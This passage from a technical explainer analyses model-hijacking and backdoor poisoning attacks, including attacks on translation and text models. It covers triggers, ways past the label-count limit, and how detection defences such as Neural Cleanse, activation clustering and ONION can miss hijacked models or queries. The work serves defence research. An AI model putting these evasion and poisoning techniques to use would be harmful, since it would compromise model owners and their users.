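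Guo and colleagues describe an attack in which an industrial spy hides a company's secret model inside one that the company releases to the public. The spy's accomplices download the public model, extract the hidden one with a key and run it on their own computers. This differs from an ordinary hijack because the spy has to rearrange the model's parameters, which a hijacker who can only submit queries cannot do. The accomplices also don't use the owner's computing power or need the owner to take the blame for anything.

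Guo and colleagues also found that they could often rearrange the parameters of a network trained only on the public task so that it did well on a secret one. A freely chosen arrangement of millions of numbers can hold a lot of information, so the secret task was encoded more in the arrangement than in the model. Extracting a second task from a model is therefore not enough to show that someone attacked its training.

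### Whether hijacking samples have a trigger

If hijacking is a kind of backdoor, hijacking samples must have a trigger. In the naive attack, the obvious candidate is that the image shows a digit. Nobody adds this feature to the image, but semantic backdoors also work without an added feature. In the "Ed Wood" experiment, for example, the trigger was a name that real reviewers had already mentioned.

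*Two-in-One* describes its text attack as "triggerless" because the hijacker does not change the input. But one of its experiments suggests that the model can use the source of a text as a trigger. The experiment simulates two hijackers who attack the same model with film reviews, one using the short reviews in SST-2 and the other the long ones in IMDB. Both hide the class in the same two sets of common words, but with opposite meanings, so words from the first set mean "positive" for short reviews and "negative" for long ones.

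A model that recognised only whether a review was positive would be trained on contradictory examples. It would probably learn the code for the short reviews, because 63,450 of the poisoned samples were short and only 25,000 were long. The second hijacker would then read most answers the wrong way round and score well below 50%.

Both attacks worked almost as well as when the hijackers used the same code. Success fell from 89.68% to 88.65% for short reviews and from 80.47% to 77.84% for long ones. *Two-in-One* attributes this to the model's ability to tell the two datasets apart, which should be easy because the short reviews average about 9 words and the long ones about 234. The paper describes the victim as a translation model, but the 89.68% matches its earlier result for a summarisation model, so it is unclear which was tested.

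The experiment shows that a model can use a text's source to choose between two planted behaviours when the training data forces it to, but not that a model hijacked with only one code does the same. Such a model may use the code for any film review, or even for any text with a strong opinion. To find out, the researchers would have to test reviews from a third source and compare them with other kinds of text.

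For disguised images, the disguise may act as the trigger. The hijacked CIFAR-10 model can classify digits only when they are camouflaged, so the camouflage is necessary for the second task. The model must also detect some difference between a camouflaged digit that looks like a ship and an ordinary ship, or it would label both as ships.

Salem and colleagues distinguish hijacking from adversarial reprogramming by saying that hijacking samples have no common feature, so knowing one does not help anyone recognise the others. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker leaves the model unmodified and surrounds every input with the same computed pattern. The distinction is a good one, but it does not settle whether camouflage is a trigger, because a trigger does not have to be a fixed pattern. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware backdoors give each image its own trigger, and researchers still call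 them backdoors.

Camouflaged samples may also share a feature that is hard for people to see. When Salem and colleagues hijacked a CIFAR-10 model with CelebA faces, the basic Chameleon attack had a success rate of 65.7%. The Adverse Chameleon attack, designed to make camouflaged samples easier for the model to distinguish from ordinary photographs, raised this to 73.7%. The change may have marked more clearly which task the model should perform, but it could also have made the faces themselves easier to classify.

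In other attacks, the hijacking samples clearly share a feature. He et al. optimise a single pattern of noise and add it to every hijacking sample, both in training and in later queries. They describe the noise as a way of making the two datasets more alike, and do not call it a trigger. They could test whether it switches the model to the second task by adding it to ordinary photographs and seeing whether the answers change.

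Li and colleagues attack an unmodified model by adding patterns called cloaks to its inputs, with one cloak computed for each class of digit. In their first design, the cloak was too strong a trigger, so the model tended to respond only to it and ignore the digit underneath. A hijacker who added the cloak for 3 would get the answer for 3 whatever the digit was, and so would learn nothing about the digit.

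To prevent this, Li and colleagues optimised each cloak so that the model would give digits from any other class one fixed label, reserved for mismatches. The hijacker can then try the cloaks in turn until the model returns a label other than that one. Each cloak works like a trigger, but the answer again depends on the digit. An attack can have a trigger and also perform a second task, so the presence of a trigger does not distinguish backdoors from hijacking.

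### What the model's answer reveals

The two attacks are easier to tell apart by what the model's answer depends on, which can be measured with information theory. The following calculation does not appear in the papers on hijacking, but it uses only the standard definition of information.

If a model gives answer a with probability $p_a$, the entropy of its answers in bits is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

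When a fixed rule maps the input's label to the answer, H is also the number of bits the answer reveals about that label. With ten equally likely labels, an answer that identifies the label reveals $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and a constant answer reveals none.

Suppose the ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common, the ten digits are equally common, every attack works perfectly, and the hijacker hides each digit in a randomly chosen photograph.

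| Attack and input | Model's answer | Bits about the photograph's label | Bits about the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one backdoor, photograph with the square | Always "airplane" | 0 | No digit present |
| Source-specific backdoor, photograph with the square | "Airplane" for trucks, the true label for the rest | 3.12 | No digit present |
| All-to-all backdoor, photograph with the square | The next class in the list | 3.32 | No digit present |
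| Hijacked model, digit hidden in a photograph | The class paired with the digit | 0 | 3.32 |

The source-specific backdoor loses 0.2 bits of information because "airplane" can mean either an airplane or a truck. The all-to-all backdoor keeps all 3.32 bits, because anyone who knows the rule can shift the answer back by one. A clean model reveals the same 3.32 bits about a photograph without any trigger, so the all-to-all backdoor adds no information.

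Only the hijacked model reveals anything about a label that the owner did not train it to recognise. These figures are upper limits because real attacks are imperfect, but the loss is small when accuracy is high. If the model classifies 99% of the digits correctly, its answer still reveals at least 3.21 bits, by Fano's inequality. Low accuracy does not necessarily mean that the answer reveals little. A model that always gave each digit its own wrong label would score 0% but still reveal all 3.32 bits to someone who corrected the label mapping.

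By the same calculation, only one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's two ambitious attacks gives the attacker new information. If all 100 two-digit numbers are equally likely, the original model's answer reveals 6.64 bits about the number. The calculator's trigger produces the sum of the digits instead, which reveals only 4.03 bits because 73, 64 and several other numbers all give 10. Someone who wants information from the calculator is therefore better off without the trigger. The face counter's trigger does add information. If one of the four people is in the photograph and all four are equally likely, a perfect attack would reveal 2 bits about who it is, while a count of the faces would normally reveal very little.

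This measure works less well for text. A faithful German translation of a film review still contains the reviewer's opinion, so *Two-in-One*'s hijacked translator may not reveal any more about that opinion than a clean one. The attack only makes the opinion easier to read, and entropy doesn't measure how much work decoding takes. For text, it is more useful to compare how well the hijacker's code works on the attacked model and on a clean one.

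### Which attack includes the other

Whether backdoors are a special case of hijacking depends on how one defines both terms. A backdoor can be defined narrowly, as giving every triggered input the same label, or broadly, as performing any second task on those inputs. Hijacking can be defined to include tasks where the answer is always the same, or to require that the hijacker learn something new from the output.

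| | Any chosen behaviour counts as a hijacking task | The hijacking task must reveal a different label |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor has one fixed label | Backdoors are a special case of hijacking | Neither includes the other |
| A backdoor can have any second task | The two are nearly the same | Hijacking is a special case of backdoors |

Salem and colleagues' claim belongs in the top left cell. But when they describe hijacking as a completely different task, they use the stricter meaning in the right-hand column, and by that meaning their claim is false for the white-square backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition belongs in the bottom row. For classifiers, the bottom right cell describes the experiments most usefully. By its definitions, the face counter and the digit reader are both hijacks and backdoors with an unusually capable payload, while the calculator and the all-to-all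 backdoor are only backdoors.

The bottom row depends on a broad idea of a trigger, in which being a digit or coming from a particular dataset is enough. If a trigger has to be something you can add to any input, the face counter still counts as a backdoor, but the naive digit reader doesn't.

Availability poisoning does not fit into any cell of the table, because both kinds of adversary want the model to keep working on ordinary inputs (f(x) = y), while an availability attacker wants it to fail on them. Treating "get everything wrong" as the second task does not help, because every ordinary input would then be a triggering input, leaving none for the original task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that when triggers occur naturally, the triggering inputs should be a small part of the ordinary ones, since otherwise the model cannot be accurate on both tasks.

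An availability attacker usually isn't aiming for a particular answer either. Gao and colleagues describe conventional poisoning as untargeted, because the attacker does not care which class loses accuracy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, also separates untargeted attacks from backdoors.

The exception is an attack that does damage only when a trigger is present, such as the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. It shares an aim with availability poisoning but is a backdoor under the broad definition, because the model is meant to keep working on inputs without the trigger.

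## How many labels a hijacking task can have

In the running example, the ten digits match the ten labels of the owner's classifier one to one. Salem and colleagues allow any hijacking task that has "similar or fewer labels" than the original task. *Vera Verto* assumes the same restriction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already limited a backdoor's answers to the owner's labels in 2020.

At the AAAI conference in 2025, He and colleagues presented an attack that hijacks ten-label models, such as CIFAR-10 models, to recognise German traffic signs from a standard collection with 43 classes. The rule appears to exclude this task and many others because they have more labels than the model.

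### Why the labels run out

The rule follows from counting labels if, as Salem and colleagues assume, the model returns only its top label and the hijacker submits each sample once.

Suppose the model has k labels and the hijacking task has m equally common classes. The hijacker reads each answer a as one particular class, g(a). A reading is correct only when the model answers a and the sample really belongs to g(a), so

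$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{a=1}^{k} P(\text{answer } a \text{ and class } g(a)) \;\le\; \sum_{a=1}^{k} P(\text{class } g(a)) \;\le\; \frac{k}{m}.$$

A hijacker who sees only the top label of a ten-label model can correctly classify at most 10/43, or 23%, of inputs drawn from 43 equally common signs. At least 33 signs have no label of their own, so the hijacker always gets them wrong. The top label gives at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, while identifying one of the 43 signs takes $\log_2 43 \approx 5.43$ bits.

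The ceiling is higher when some classes are more common than others, because the hijacker can reserve the labels for the most common classes. The real traffic-sign collection is unbalanced in this way. Li and colleagues took 4,800 test images from its ten most common signs, or 38% of the full test set of 12,630, so the ceiling on that test set is at least 38%.

A hijacking attack can fail even when the model has enough labels. He et al. rebuilt the Chameleon attacks from their published description and tried to make a model for handwritten digits read house numbers cropped from street photographs. Both tasks have ten classes, but the hijacked models were less than a tenth as accurate on house numbers as a clean model, which is about as good as guessing. The attacks did better when a model for house numbers was hijacked to read handwritten digits.

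### Using more than one query

A hijacker who submits q different versions of a sample gets one of $k^q$ possible sequences of answers, so the ceiling on accuracy rises to $k^q/m$, or 100% if that is smaller. This holds even if the hijacker chooses each version after seeing the previous answers.

Two queries to a ten-label model can produce 100 different label sequences, enough for 43 signs. A spam filter with two labels would need six queries, since five allow only 32 sequences and six allow 64. Submitting the same image repeatedly does not help, because an ordinary classifier gives it the same label each time.

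Salem and colleagues tried an attack that queries the model twice, using backdoor triggers to make the two versions of the input differ. The hijacker sorts the hijacking task's classes into groups and designs a coloured corner square for each group. Some poisoned samples have no square, and their label indicates the group. Others have their group's square, and their label is the remainder when the class number is divided by the number of original labels.

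With 43 signs numbered from 0 to 42, the hijacker can find a sign's number one digit at a time. Signs 0 to 9 form group 0, signs 10 to 19 form group 1, and so on. Suppose the hijacker submits an image of sign 27 to a CIFAR-10 model. The model first outputs "bird", which is class 2, so the sign is in group 2. The hijacker adds that group's square to the image and submits it again. The model then outputs "horse", which is class 7, so the sign is number 27.

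Salem and colleagues tested the two-step method by hijacking a CIFAR-10 model with handwritten digits. Utility barely changed, but the success rate fell below 30%, compared with 99% for the ordinary attack. They describe this as a trade-off between having more labels than the original task and the attack's performance. But the experiment had ten digits and ten labels, so a single query would have been enough, and the lower success rate must come from the two-step method.

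For the success rate to fall below 30%, at least one step must have been right less than 55% of the time, but the paper does not report which one. Small errors at each step cannot explain such a low rate, because the hijacker would still get 98% of the digits right if each step were right 99% of the time. A possible cause is that images of the same digit have two different labels in the training data, and only a small square shows which label applies.

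A simpler design with only one trigger might do better. The model would give the group without the trigger and the remainder with it. The hijacker could then submit both versions of the sample at once, so a wrong first answer would not lead to the wrong trigger for the second query. In either design, a backdoor trigger selects which question about the sample the model answers, so the attack is a hijack that uses a backdoor technique to get past the label limit.

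### A label kept in reserve

In Li and colleagues' attack, the hijacking task must have at least one label fewer than the original task, because the hijacker tries a different cloak for each class and needs one of the owner's labels to mean "wrong cloak". With CIFAR-10 as the original task, that leaves nine labels, so they randomly chose nine of the ten digits. Their 92.75% success rate therefore covers only those nine. If all ten digits were equally common, the hijacked model would get only about 83% right. Against a model with 100 classes, they had enough labels to include every digit.

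Li and colleagues say that a hijacking task cannot have more classes than the original task, and that this limit holds for all existing studies. They attribute it to the reserved label. The reserved label explains why their own attack covers only nine digits, but the general limit comes from the counting argument above. That argument does not apply to their attack, because their hijacker submits nine versions of each digit and reads the class probabilities each time, which allows far more than ten different results.

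Their attack is limited because it gives each digit its own label. The hijacker already knows which cloak is on the image, so all the cloaks could share one label for a match, such as "cat", and another for a mismatch, such as "truck". In principle, two labels would then be enough for any number of classes, but the hijacker would need one query per class.

Sharing a label would probably make the attack less accurate, though. Li and colleagues pair each hijacking class with an original class that the model already tends to confuse it with. For nine traffic signs in a CIFAR-10 model, this raised the success rate to 75.45%, from 43.85% when they paired the classes in numerical order. One shared label could not suit all nine signs equally well.

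When Li and colleagues hijacked a 100-class model to recognise between two and ten types of traffic sign, success rose at first, peaked at around six or eight types and then fell. The limit of 99 classes does not explain this pattern, because all these tasks were far below it. Li and colleagues suspect an interaction between the model's architecture and the difficulty of the original task, but they did not investigate it.

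### Reading the scores instead of the label

CAMH, an attack by He and colleagues, gets past the limit by using more of the model's output. It also assumes a more powerful adversary than in the running example. This adversary trains the model, either as a contractor for the owner or before uploading it to a model-sharing site, and can later read its logits. Nobody else inspects the training data, so the adversary does not need to disguise it.

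Let $C_1$ be the number of original labels and $C_2$ the number of hijacking classes. For an image x, the model f returns $C_1$ logits. During training, the adversary attaches an extra layer after this output, which turns the $C_1$ logits into $C_2$ new scores:

$$z = W f(x + \delta) + b.$$

Here δ is the noise pattern the adversary adds to every hijacking sample, W is a $C_2 \times C_1$ table of weights, and b is a list of $C_2$ constants. The largest score in z gives the hijacking class. For 43 signs and ten labels, the layer has 430 weights and 43 constants, a tiny fraction of the model's size.

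The adversary removes the layer before handing over the model, so the owner receives what looks like an ordinary ten-label classifier. To use the second task, the adversary adds the noise to a photograph of a sign, submits it, and runs the ten returned logits on another computer through the private layer, which replaces the label mapping.

Ten logits can separate more than ten classes because they are real numbers, and even two can be enough. Suppose training spaces the logit pairs for m classes evenly around a circle, and $u_j$ is the direction from the centre to class j. If the private layer scores class j as $u_j \cdot y$ for a logit pair y, the class whose direction is closest to y gets the highest score. With 43 classes, neighbouring directions are 8.4 degrees apart, so a small error in the logits would lead to the wrong class.

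Ten logits can encode many more labels. If the model made each logit either high or low, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, and a layer of this kind can distinguish them all. The patterns do not have to interfere with the original task, since the right label must have the highest logit only for ordinary images.

The main text and the appendix describe CAMH's training procedure differently, which affects how to classify the attack. In each round, the adversary trains the model on the original data, then trains the private layer on the hijacking data, and then adjusts the noise. According to the main text, the hijacking data also changes the model's own parameters, but in the appendix's algorithm it changes only the layer and the noise. If that algorithm were complete, the owner would have a clean model, and CAMH would not be a training-time attack.

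The main text is probably right. Some hijacked models did better than clean ones at their original task, and He and colleagues attribute this to the added hijacking data, which could help only if the model had learned from it. They do not report how well a private layer would work on a clean model's logits. That comparison would show how much of the hijacked model's performance on the second task comes from the attack.

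### Ratios that look like accuracies

He et al. report their results as two ratios. The camouflage ratio is the hijacked model's accuracy on the original task divided by that of a clean model. The exploitability ratio is the hijacked model's accuracy on the hijacking task divided by that of a clean model trained only for that task.

The camouflage ratio was about 98% or higher in nearly all the experiments. With an 18-layer network, the exploitability ratio was at least 85% in six of the eight pairs of tasks. The two exceptions were a handwritten-digit model hijacked to classify traffic signs and a CIFAR-10 model hijacked to classify CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The paper's text mistakenly reverses the second pair, but the results figure shows 91.44% for a CIFAR-100 model hijacked to classify CIFAR-10.

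Neither ratio is an accuracy. For one pair of tasks, the appendix gives both numbers: the hijacked model classified 91.82% of house numbers correctly, while the exploitability ratio was 96.01%. The gap is wider for harder tasks, on which even a clean model makes many mistakes. Multiplying the ratio by the clean model's accuracy, which is also in the appendix, gives the hijacked model's accuracy. These are the results for the three pairs that break the label rule:

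| Original task | Hijacking task | Exploitability ratio | Clean model's accuracy | Hijacked model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Traffic signs, 43 classes | 63.51% | 92.71% | 59% |
| House numbers, 10 classes | Traffic signs, 43 classes | 85.00% | 92.71% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 65.36% | 61.57% | 40% |

A larger, 34-layer network raised the three accuracies to 67%, 82% and 43%.

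CIFAR-100 is the clearest evidence that CAMH exceeds the limit, because its classes are equally common. A hijacker who saw only the top label could classify at most 10% of the images correctly, while CAMH reached 40%. The traffic-sign results are harder to compare with the limit, which would be 23% if the signs were equally common but is higher because they aren't.

The first two rows of the table have the same numbers of classes but very different results, so the label count cannot be the only obstacle. He and colleagues point out that handwritten digits and traffic signs look very different. In their introduction, they claim an exploitability ratio above 85% even with four times as many hijacking classes as original ones, but at best this is true only of the model for house numbers.

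The number of classes still affects how well hijacking works. When He and colleagues hijacked a CIFAR-10 model with 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the exploitability ratio fell as the number of classes rose. Larger tasks can also be harder when the hijacking task has no more classes than the original. Shi and colleagues, who always stay within that limit, attribute the lower success of their 100-class attacks to the difficulty of distilling datasets with so many classes.

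He and colleagues also tested the private layer without the noise, but only by hijacking a handwritten-digit model to classify house numbers, a task that did not need the layer. With the smaller network, adding the layer did not improve the exploitability ratio, which went from 92.23% to 91.97%. The experiment does not measure how much the layer helps when the hijacking task has more labels than the original task.

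### Why text output loosens the rule

A translation model has no fixed list of labels to limit how many classes a hijacking task can have. Ditto, the word-choice attack, instead needs a separate set of words for each class. Of the tasks that *Two-in-One* hid in a translator, the one with the most classes, four, came closest to the accuracy of a model trained directly for it, so four classes were not yet too many for the attack.

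The 232 German stopwords would be enough to give 43 classes five words each. An experiment with two classes suggests that five words per class can work, since reducing each set from 116 words to five lowered the success rate only from 84.63% to 80.85%. With one word per class, it fell to 49.54%, no better than guessing. With 43 sets, however, an ordinary translation would contain many words from the wrong sets, and *Two-in-One* tested far fewer classes.

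The length of the text also limits the number of labels, since a nine-word film review leaves little room for a code. One translation can still carry more than one kind of signal. *Two-in-One* hijacked the same translator with three tasks, which had two, three and four classes, and each task worked about as well as it did alone.

The rule also applies to text classifiers. *Two-in-One* hijacked a model that sorts news articles into four topics, using it to label film reviews as positive or negative. The hijacked model classified 91.28% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.32% for a clean model trained on reviews. The reverse attack, using a two-label review classifier to sort news into four equally common topics, could not exceed 50% accuracy if the attacker made one query per article and saw only the top label.

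### What hiding the scores would change

If the owner returns only the top label, CAMH's private layer receives no logits, and the ceiling of k/m applies again to each query. The hijacker could still send several queries, but in the only test of a two-query attack, the success rate was below 30%. Hiding the scores does not protect against tasks within the limit, because the Chameleon attacks do not need the scores.

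Returning probabilities instead of logits would make little difference. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for all labels, so the differences between logits stay the same. An adversary could train the private layer on these logarithms from the start. Rounding the probabilities would remove more information, but a ten-label model that returned only its top two labels, in order, could still give 10 × 9 = 90 different answers.

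An adversary who can only poison the data might also be able to use this extra output. The hijacker could give each traffic sign its own pair of labels, such as "bird" and "horse", and label half of that sign's images with each. A model that cannot tell the two halves apart minimises its loss by giving each label a probability of 50%. Ten labels form 45 pairs, enough for 43 signs, and the hijacker would only need to see the top two labels to identify a sign. The counting argument allows this scheme, but it may work poorly in practice, and neither He and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tried it.

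The rule therefore limits what a hijacker can read from one answer, not which tasks a model can learn. It also rarely hinders the harmful uses Salem and colleagues describe. Checking whether a photograph shows one particular person takes two labels, and a hijacker who needs only the type of traffic sign can merge the 43 classes into ten.

A second task with more classes (m) than the model has labels (k) is a reason to check what output the attacker could see, but it isn't evidence against hijacking. If the attacker sent one query per sample and saw only the top label, accuracy on equally common classes cannot exceed k/m, so a higher reported number must be something else, such as a ratio.

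## Tests that tell the attacks apart, and how they mislead

A tester with a suspect model can check for all three attacks in four steps:

1. Measure accuracy on clean data for the original task, class by class, and compare it with the accuracy of a model the tester trusts.
2. Search for a trigger, meaning a small change that sends inputs of every class to one label.
3. Submit inputs from outside the original task to both models, and see whether the suspect model sorts them into groups that the trusted model does not.
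4. Inspect the training data: what the examples show, whether the labels fit, and who supplied them.

The table gives the expected results for the three adversaries of the running example and for a hijacker who disguises the digits as photographs.

| Test | Availability attacker | Backdoor attacker | Hijacker, plain digits | Hijacker, disguised digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Lower, or unchanged if the false labels are scattered | About the same | About the same | About the same |
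| Trigger search | No label stands out | "Airplane" stands out | Probably no label stands out | Probably no label stands out |
| Plain digits as input | Much like the trusted model | Much like the trusted model | A different label for each digit | No usable pattern |
| Training data | Photographs with wrong labels | White squares, all labelled "airplane" | Digits among the photographs | Slightly blemished photographs, mostly with wrong labels |

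A tester should run all four tests even if an early one finds something, because one dataset can contain more than one attack.

The first row applies only if the hijack works. When Li and colleagues tried to hijack a federated model with 100 classes by poisoning, the attempts mostly failed (no poisoning attempt in the paper had a success rate above about 22%) but could still do damage. In one version, the adversary disguised traffic signs and scaled up the parameter changes sent to the server, and accuracy on the original task fell from 54.6% to 31.0%. Anyone who saw only the finished model would probably call this an availability attack.

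In the same experiments, accuracy fell noticeably in the round when the adversary sent poisoned changes, then recovered as honest clients continued training. A server that tests the model after every round could notice the drop even if the final score looks normal.

### How a trigger search works

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) searches for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. Wang, Yao and colleagues reason that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label. Getting a model to label every photograph "airplane" should normally take a large change to the photographs, but if the model has a backdoor to that label, a change the size of the trigger is enough.

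For a candidate label t, the method looks for a pattern Δ of pixel colours and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern and 0 leaves it alone, so the altered image is $(1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$. The search minimises

$$\ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is small when the model answers t. The second adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the overwritten pixels. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with label t.

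After repeating this for every label, the tester checks whether one mask is unusually small. If s is a mask's size, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose the search on a CIFAR-10 model needs 9 pixels for "airplane" and 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 100 for the other nine labels. The median is 77.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so "airplane" has an index of 3.7. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its mask is on the small side and its index is above 2.

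The researchers tested six backdoored models for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were below 2. For the digit model, the search found a pattern of size 12 in the same corner as the attacker's 16-pixel square. The method was less precise about which labels were infected. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right label but also 23 others. Where the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, they poisoned 10–20% of the training data, so the results are weaker evidence about backdoors planted with very little poison.

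### Why a hijacked model may pass the search

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it sends inputs of every class to one label, and that most labels are uninfected. Many backdoors break one of these assumptions. An all-to-all backdoor has no single target label, and a source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from one class. Wang and colleagues propose a modified search for the source-specific case. Wang, Mei and colleagues add in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

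The digit reader breaks the assumptions in a different way. The model may recognise a 3 only when the digit fills the whole image. In that case, no small mark would turn a photograph of a truck into a "cat", and the search would find nothing unusual. If a small 3 drawn over the truck were enough, a small 7 would probably produce "horse", and so on for all ten labels. Every mask would then be small, and none would stand out, because the method compares the labels only with one another.

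This is a prediction, because Salem and colleagues did not run a trigger search on their hijacked models. A tester could catch the second case by comparing the mask sizes with those of a trusted model, which should all be larger.

### Looking for structure in the answers

The third test requires labelled examples of a suspected second task. If that task is recognizing handwritten digits, the tester counts how often the model gives each answer to each digit, chooses the label mapping that best fits half of the digits, and scores it on the other half. Scoring it on the same half would inflate any model's score, because some mapping always fits a little better than chance.

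The tester has to run the trusted model through the same procedure, since it must also give each digit one of its labels and might call most 1s "airplane" and most 0s "frog" because of their shapes. The result is suspicious if the suspect model scores much higher than the trusted one. This test can expose the naive attack, but not a camouflaged one unless the tester has the disguising network.

The tester might check whether a translation model's quality changes on the suspected kind of text. *Two-in-One* reports such a comparison using BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

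| Text | BLEU, clean translator | BLEU, hijacked translator |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28.41 | 28.34 |
| Tweets | 36.31 | 30.95 |
| News articles | 18.40 | 34.66 |

The hijacked model was worse on tweets, the same on film reviews and much better on news. *Two-in-One* attributes the improvement to the poisoned data, which taught the model to handle longer texts and new vocabulary. The reference translations may also have contributed, because both they and the translations that the attack edited to make its poison came from a public translation model. Either way, translation quality is a poor sign of hijacking.

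### Inspecting the training data

A tester who has the training data can group it by how the model represents it internally. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for models trained on data from untrusted sources. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes the general method. The tester clusters the inputs by their activations, the values they produce inside the network, to separate clean inputs from triggered ones, then removes or relabels the triggered inputs and retrains the model.

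In the running example, the images labelled "cat" in the plain hijacker's dataset should fall into two clusters, cats and handwritten 3s. The images labelled "airplane" in the backdoor attacker's dataset should also fall into two, with and without the white square. The tester can't assume that the smaller cluster is the poison, because the backdoor attacker added 10,000 images to the owner's 5,000 airplanes. The content of the extra clusters distinguishes the two attacks. The backdoor produces a single extra cluster, in which pictures of everything carry the same mark. The hijack produces an extra cluster under each label, each containing a different digit.

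Counting the images under each label would also expose this backdoor, since "airplane" would have 15,000 and every other label 5,000. The imbalance would be much smaller if the attacker added only 500 images. The hijacker can spread 10,000 digits evenly across the labels, so that each has 6,000 images.

Disguised digits are harder to tell from an availability attack, because both datasets contain photographs with wrong labels. A tester could set aside the mislabelled photographs, train a new classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If the false labels are random, the classifier cannot do much better than guessing. If they follow hidden digits, it should do well, since the victim model learned the same labels with 99% success. If an attacker labels every truck "frog", the labels are also predictable, but a person can predict them from the visible object.

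If the content of the data is ambiguous, its origin can help. Thousands of mislabelled photographs from one contributor, for example, are a reason to look for a hidden task.

### Defences tried on hijacking

Experiments with defences show that a hijacker's queries are hard to recognise. Salem and colleagues trained a network to clean up CIFAR-10 photographs and passed every query through this network before sending it to the hijacked model. Li and colleagues tried two defences against their own attack, which adds pixel patterns called cloaks to digits without changing the model.

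| Defence | Hijacking task | Success before and after | Accuracy on the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Digits | 99%, 11.1% | Fell by 37.2 points |
| Denoising | CelebA faces | 73.7%, 18.4% | Fell by 41.6 points |
| Feature squeezing, strict | Cloaked digits | 92.75%, 12.2% | 88.0%, 57.4% |
| Feature squeezing, lenient | Cloaked digits | 92.75%, 89.3% | 88.0%, 86.4% |
| Comparing queries in a group | Cloaked digits | 92.75%, 11.6% | No cost, according to Li and colleagues |

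Denoising nearly eliminated the second task, but the models then classified only about half of ordinary photographs correctly. Salem and colleagues denoised only the queries. A model trained on denoised photographs might lose less accuracy, but its training data would also include denoised poison, so it might learn the second task again.

Feature squeezing simplifies an image and rejects it if the model's output changes too much. It rejected many ordinary photographs when the threshold was strict and let most cloaked digits through when the threshold was lenient.

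The last defence in the table relies on the hijacker submitting one digit under several cloaks, only one of which matches. The owner looks for a group of queries in which one image has very different internal features from the rest. This works if the queries arrive together, but Li and colleagues admit that a hijacker could spread them among other users' queries.

Salem and colleagues also considered rejecting queries based on the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels. The entropies for ordinary photographs and camouflaged samples overlapped, so any threshold would reject many legitimate queries. This overlap is unsurprising because the model had learned to classify camouflaged samples by training on 40,000 of them. The owner would also need camouflaged samples to choose a threshold.

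*Two-in-One* tested ONION, a text defence that looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent, on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned German translations. At the setting that flagged the fewest sentences, ONION caught 77.2% of the poisoned ones but also flagged 51.1% of the clean ones. At the most sensitive setting, it flagged 97.1% and 94.8%, respectively.

ONION looks more useful on a test set that is half poison than it would be in practice. The full training set had about 4.5 million clean sentence pairs and 63,450 poisoned ones. At the same rates, ONION would flag about 2.4 million pairs, of which only 2% would be poisoned, compared with 1.4% of the whole dataset. An owner who deleted them would lose half the clean data and still keep more than 14,000 poisoned pairs.

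### A second task without tampering

Several attacks can make an unaltered model perform a second task, so the most serious mistake a tester can make is to treat a working second task as proof of tampering.

In adversarial reprogramming, the adversary changes only the input. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) defines it as follows. A network performs a task F, the adversary wants a task G, and the adversary looks for two functions such that

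$$G \approx h_{\text{out}} \circ F \circ h_{\text{in}}.$$

The function $h_{\text{in}}$ turns the adversary's input into one the network accepts, and $h_{\text{out}}$ translates the network's answer back. A hijacked model satisfies the same equation, with the disguise C as $h_{\text{in}}$ and the reversed label mapping as $h_{\text{out}}$. The only difference is whether the adversary changed F, which we cannot determine just by checking that the second task works.

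Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They took six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and assigned the first ten classes to the digits. They placed each small digit in the centre of a much larger image and filled the area around it with a coloured pattern, the "program". They used the network's parameters to adjust the pattern and make the correct label as probable as possible. The same pattern surrounds every digit, so the adversary computes it only once.

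| Second task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Count white squares, from 1 to 10 | 97.6–99.99% |
| Read handwritten digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| Read digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8–97.2% |
| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6–69.1% |

Shuffling the pixels removes any resemblance between digits and photographs, so the networks were not just reusing shape features learned from photographs. Training still mattered, since five of the six networks classified 10–45% of the digits correctly when their parameters were random, though the sixth reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that badly scaled random parameters may explain the low scores.

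The pattern has to change how the network processes the digit, which is impossible in a linear model. If such a model receives a digit x and a program θ, its score for a label is

$$v_x \cdot x + v_\theta \cdot \theta.$$

In a linear model, the program adds the same constant to each label's score whatever the digit is, so it can favour a label but cannot help the model tell a 3 from an 8. Deep networks are not linear, so the program can affect how they respond to the digit.

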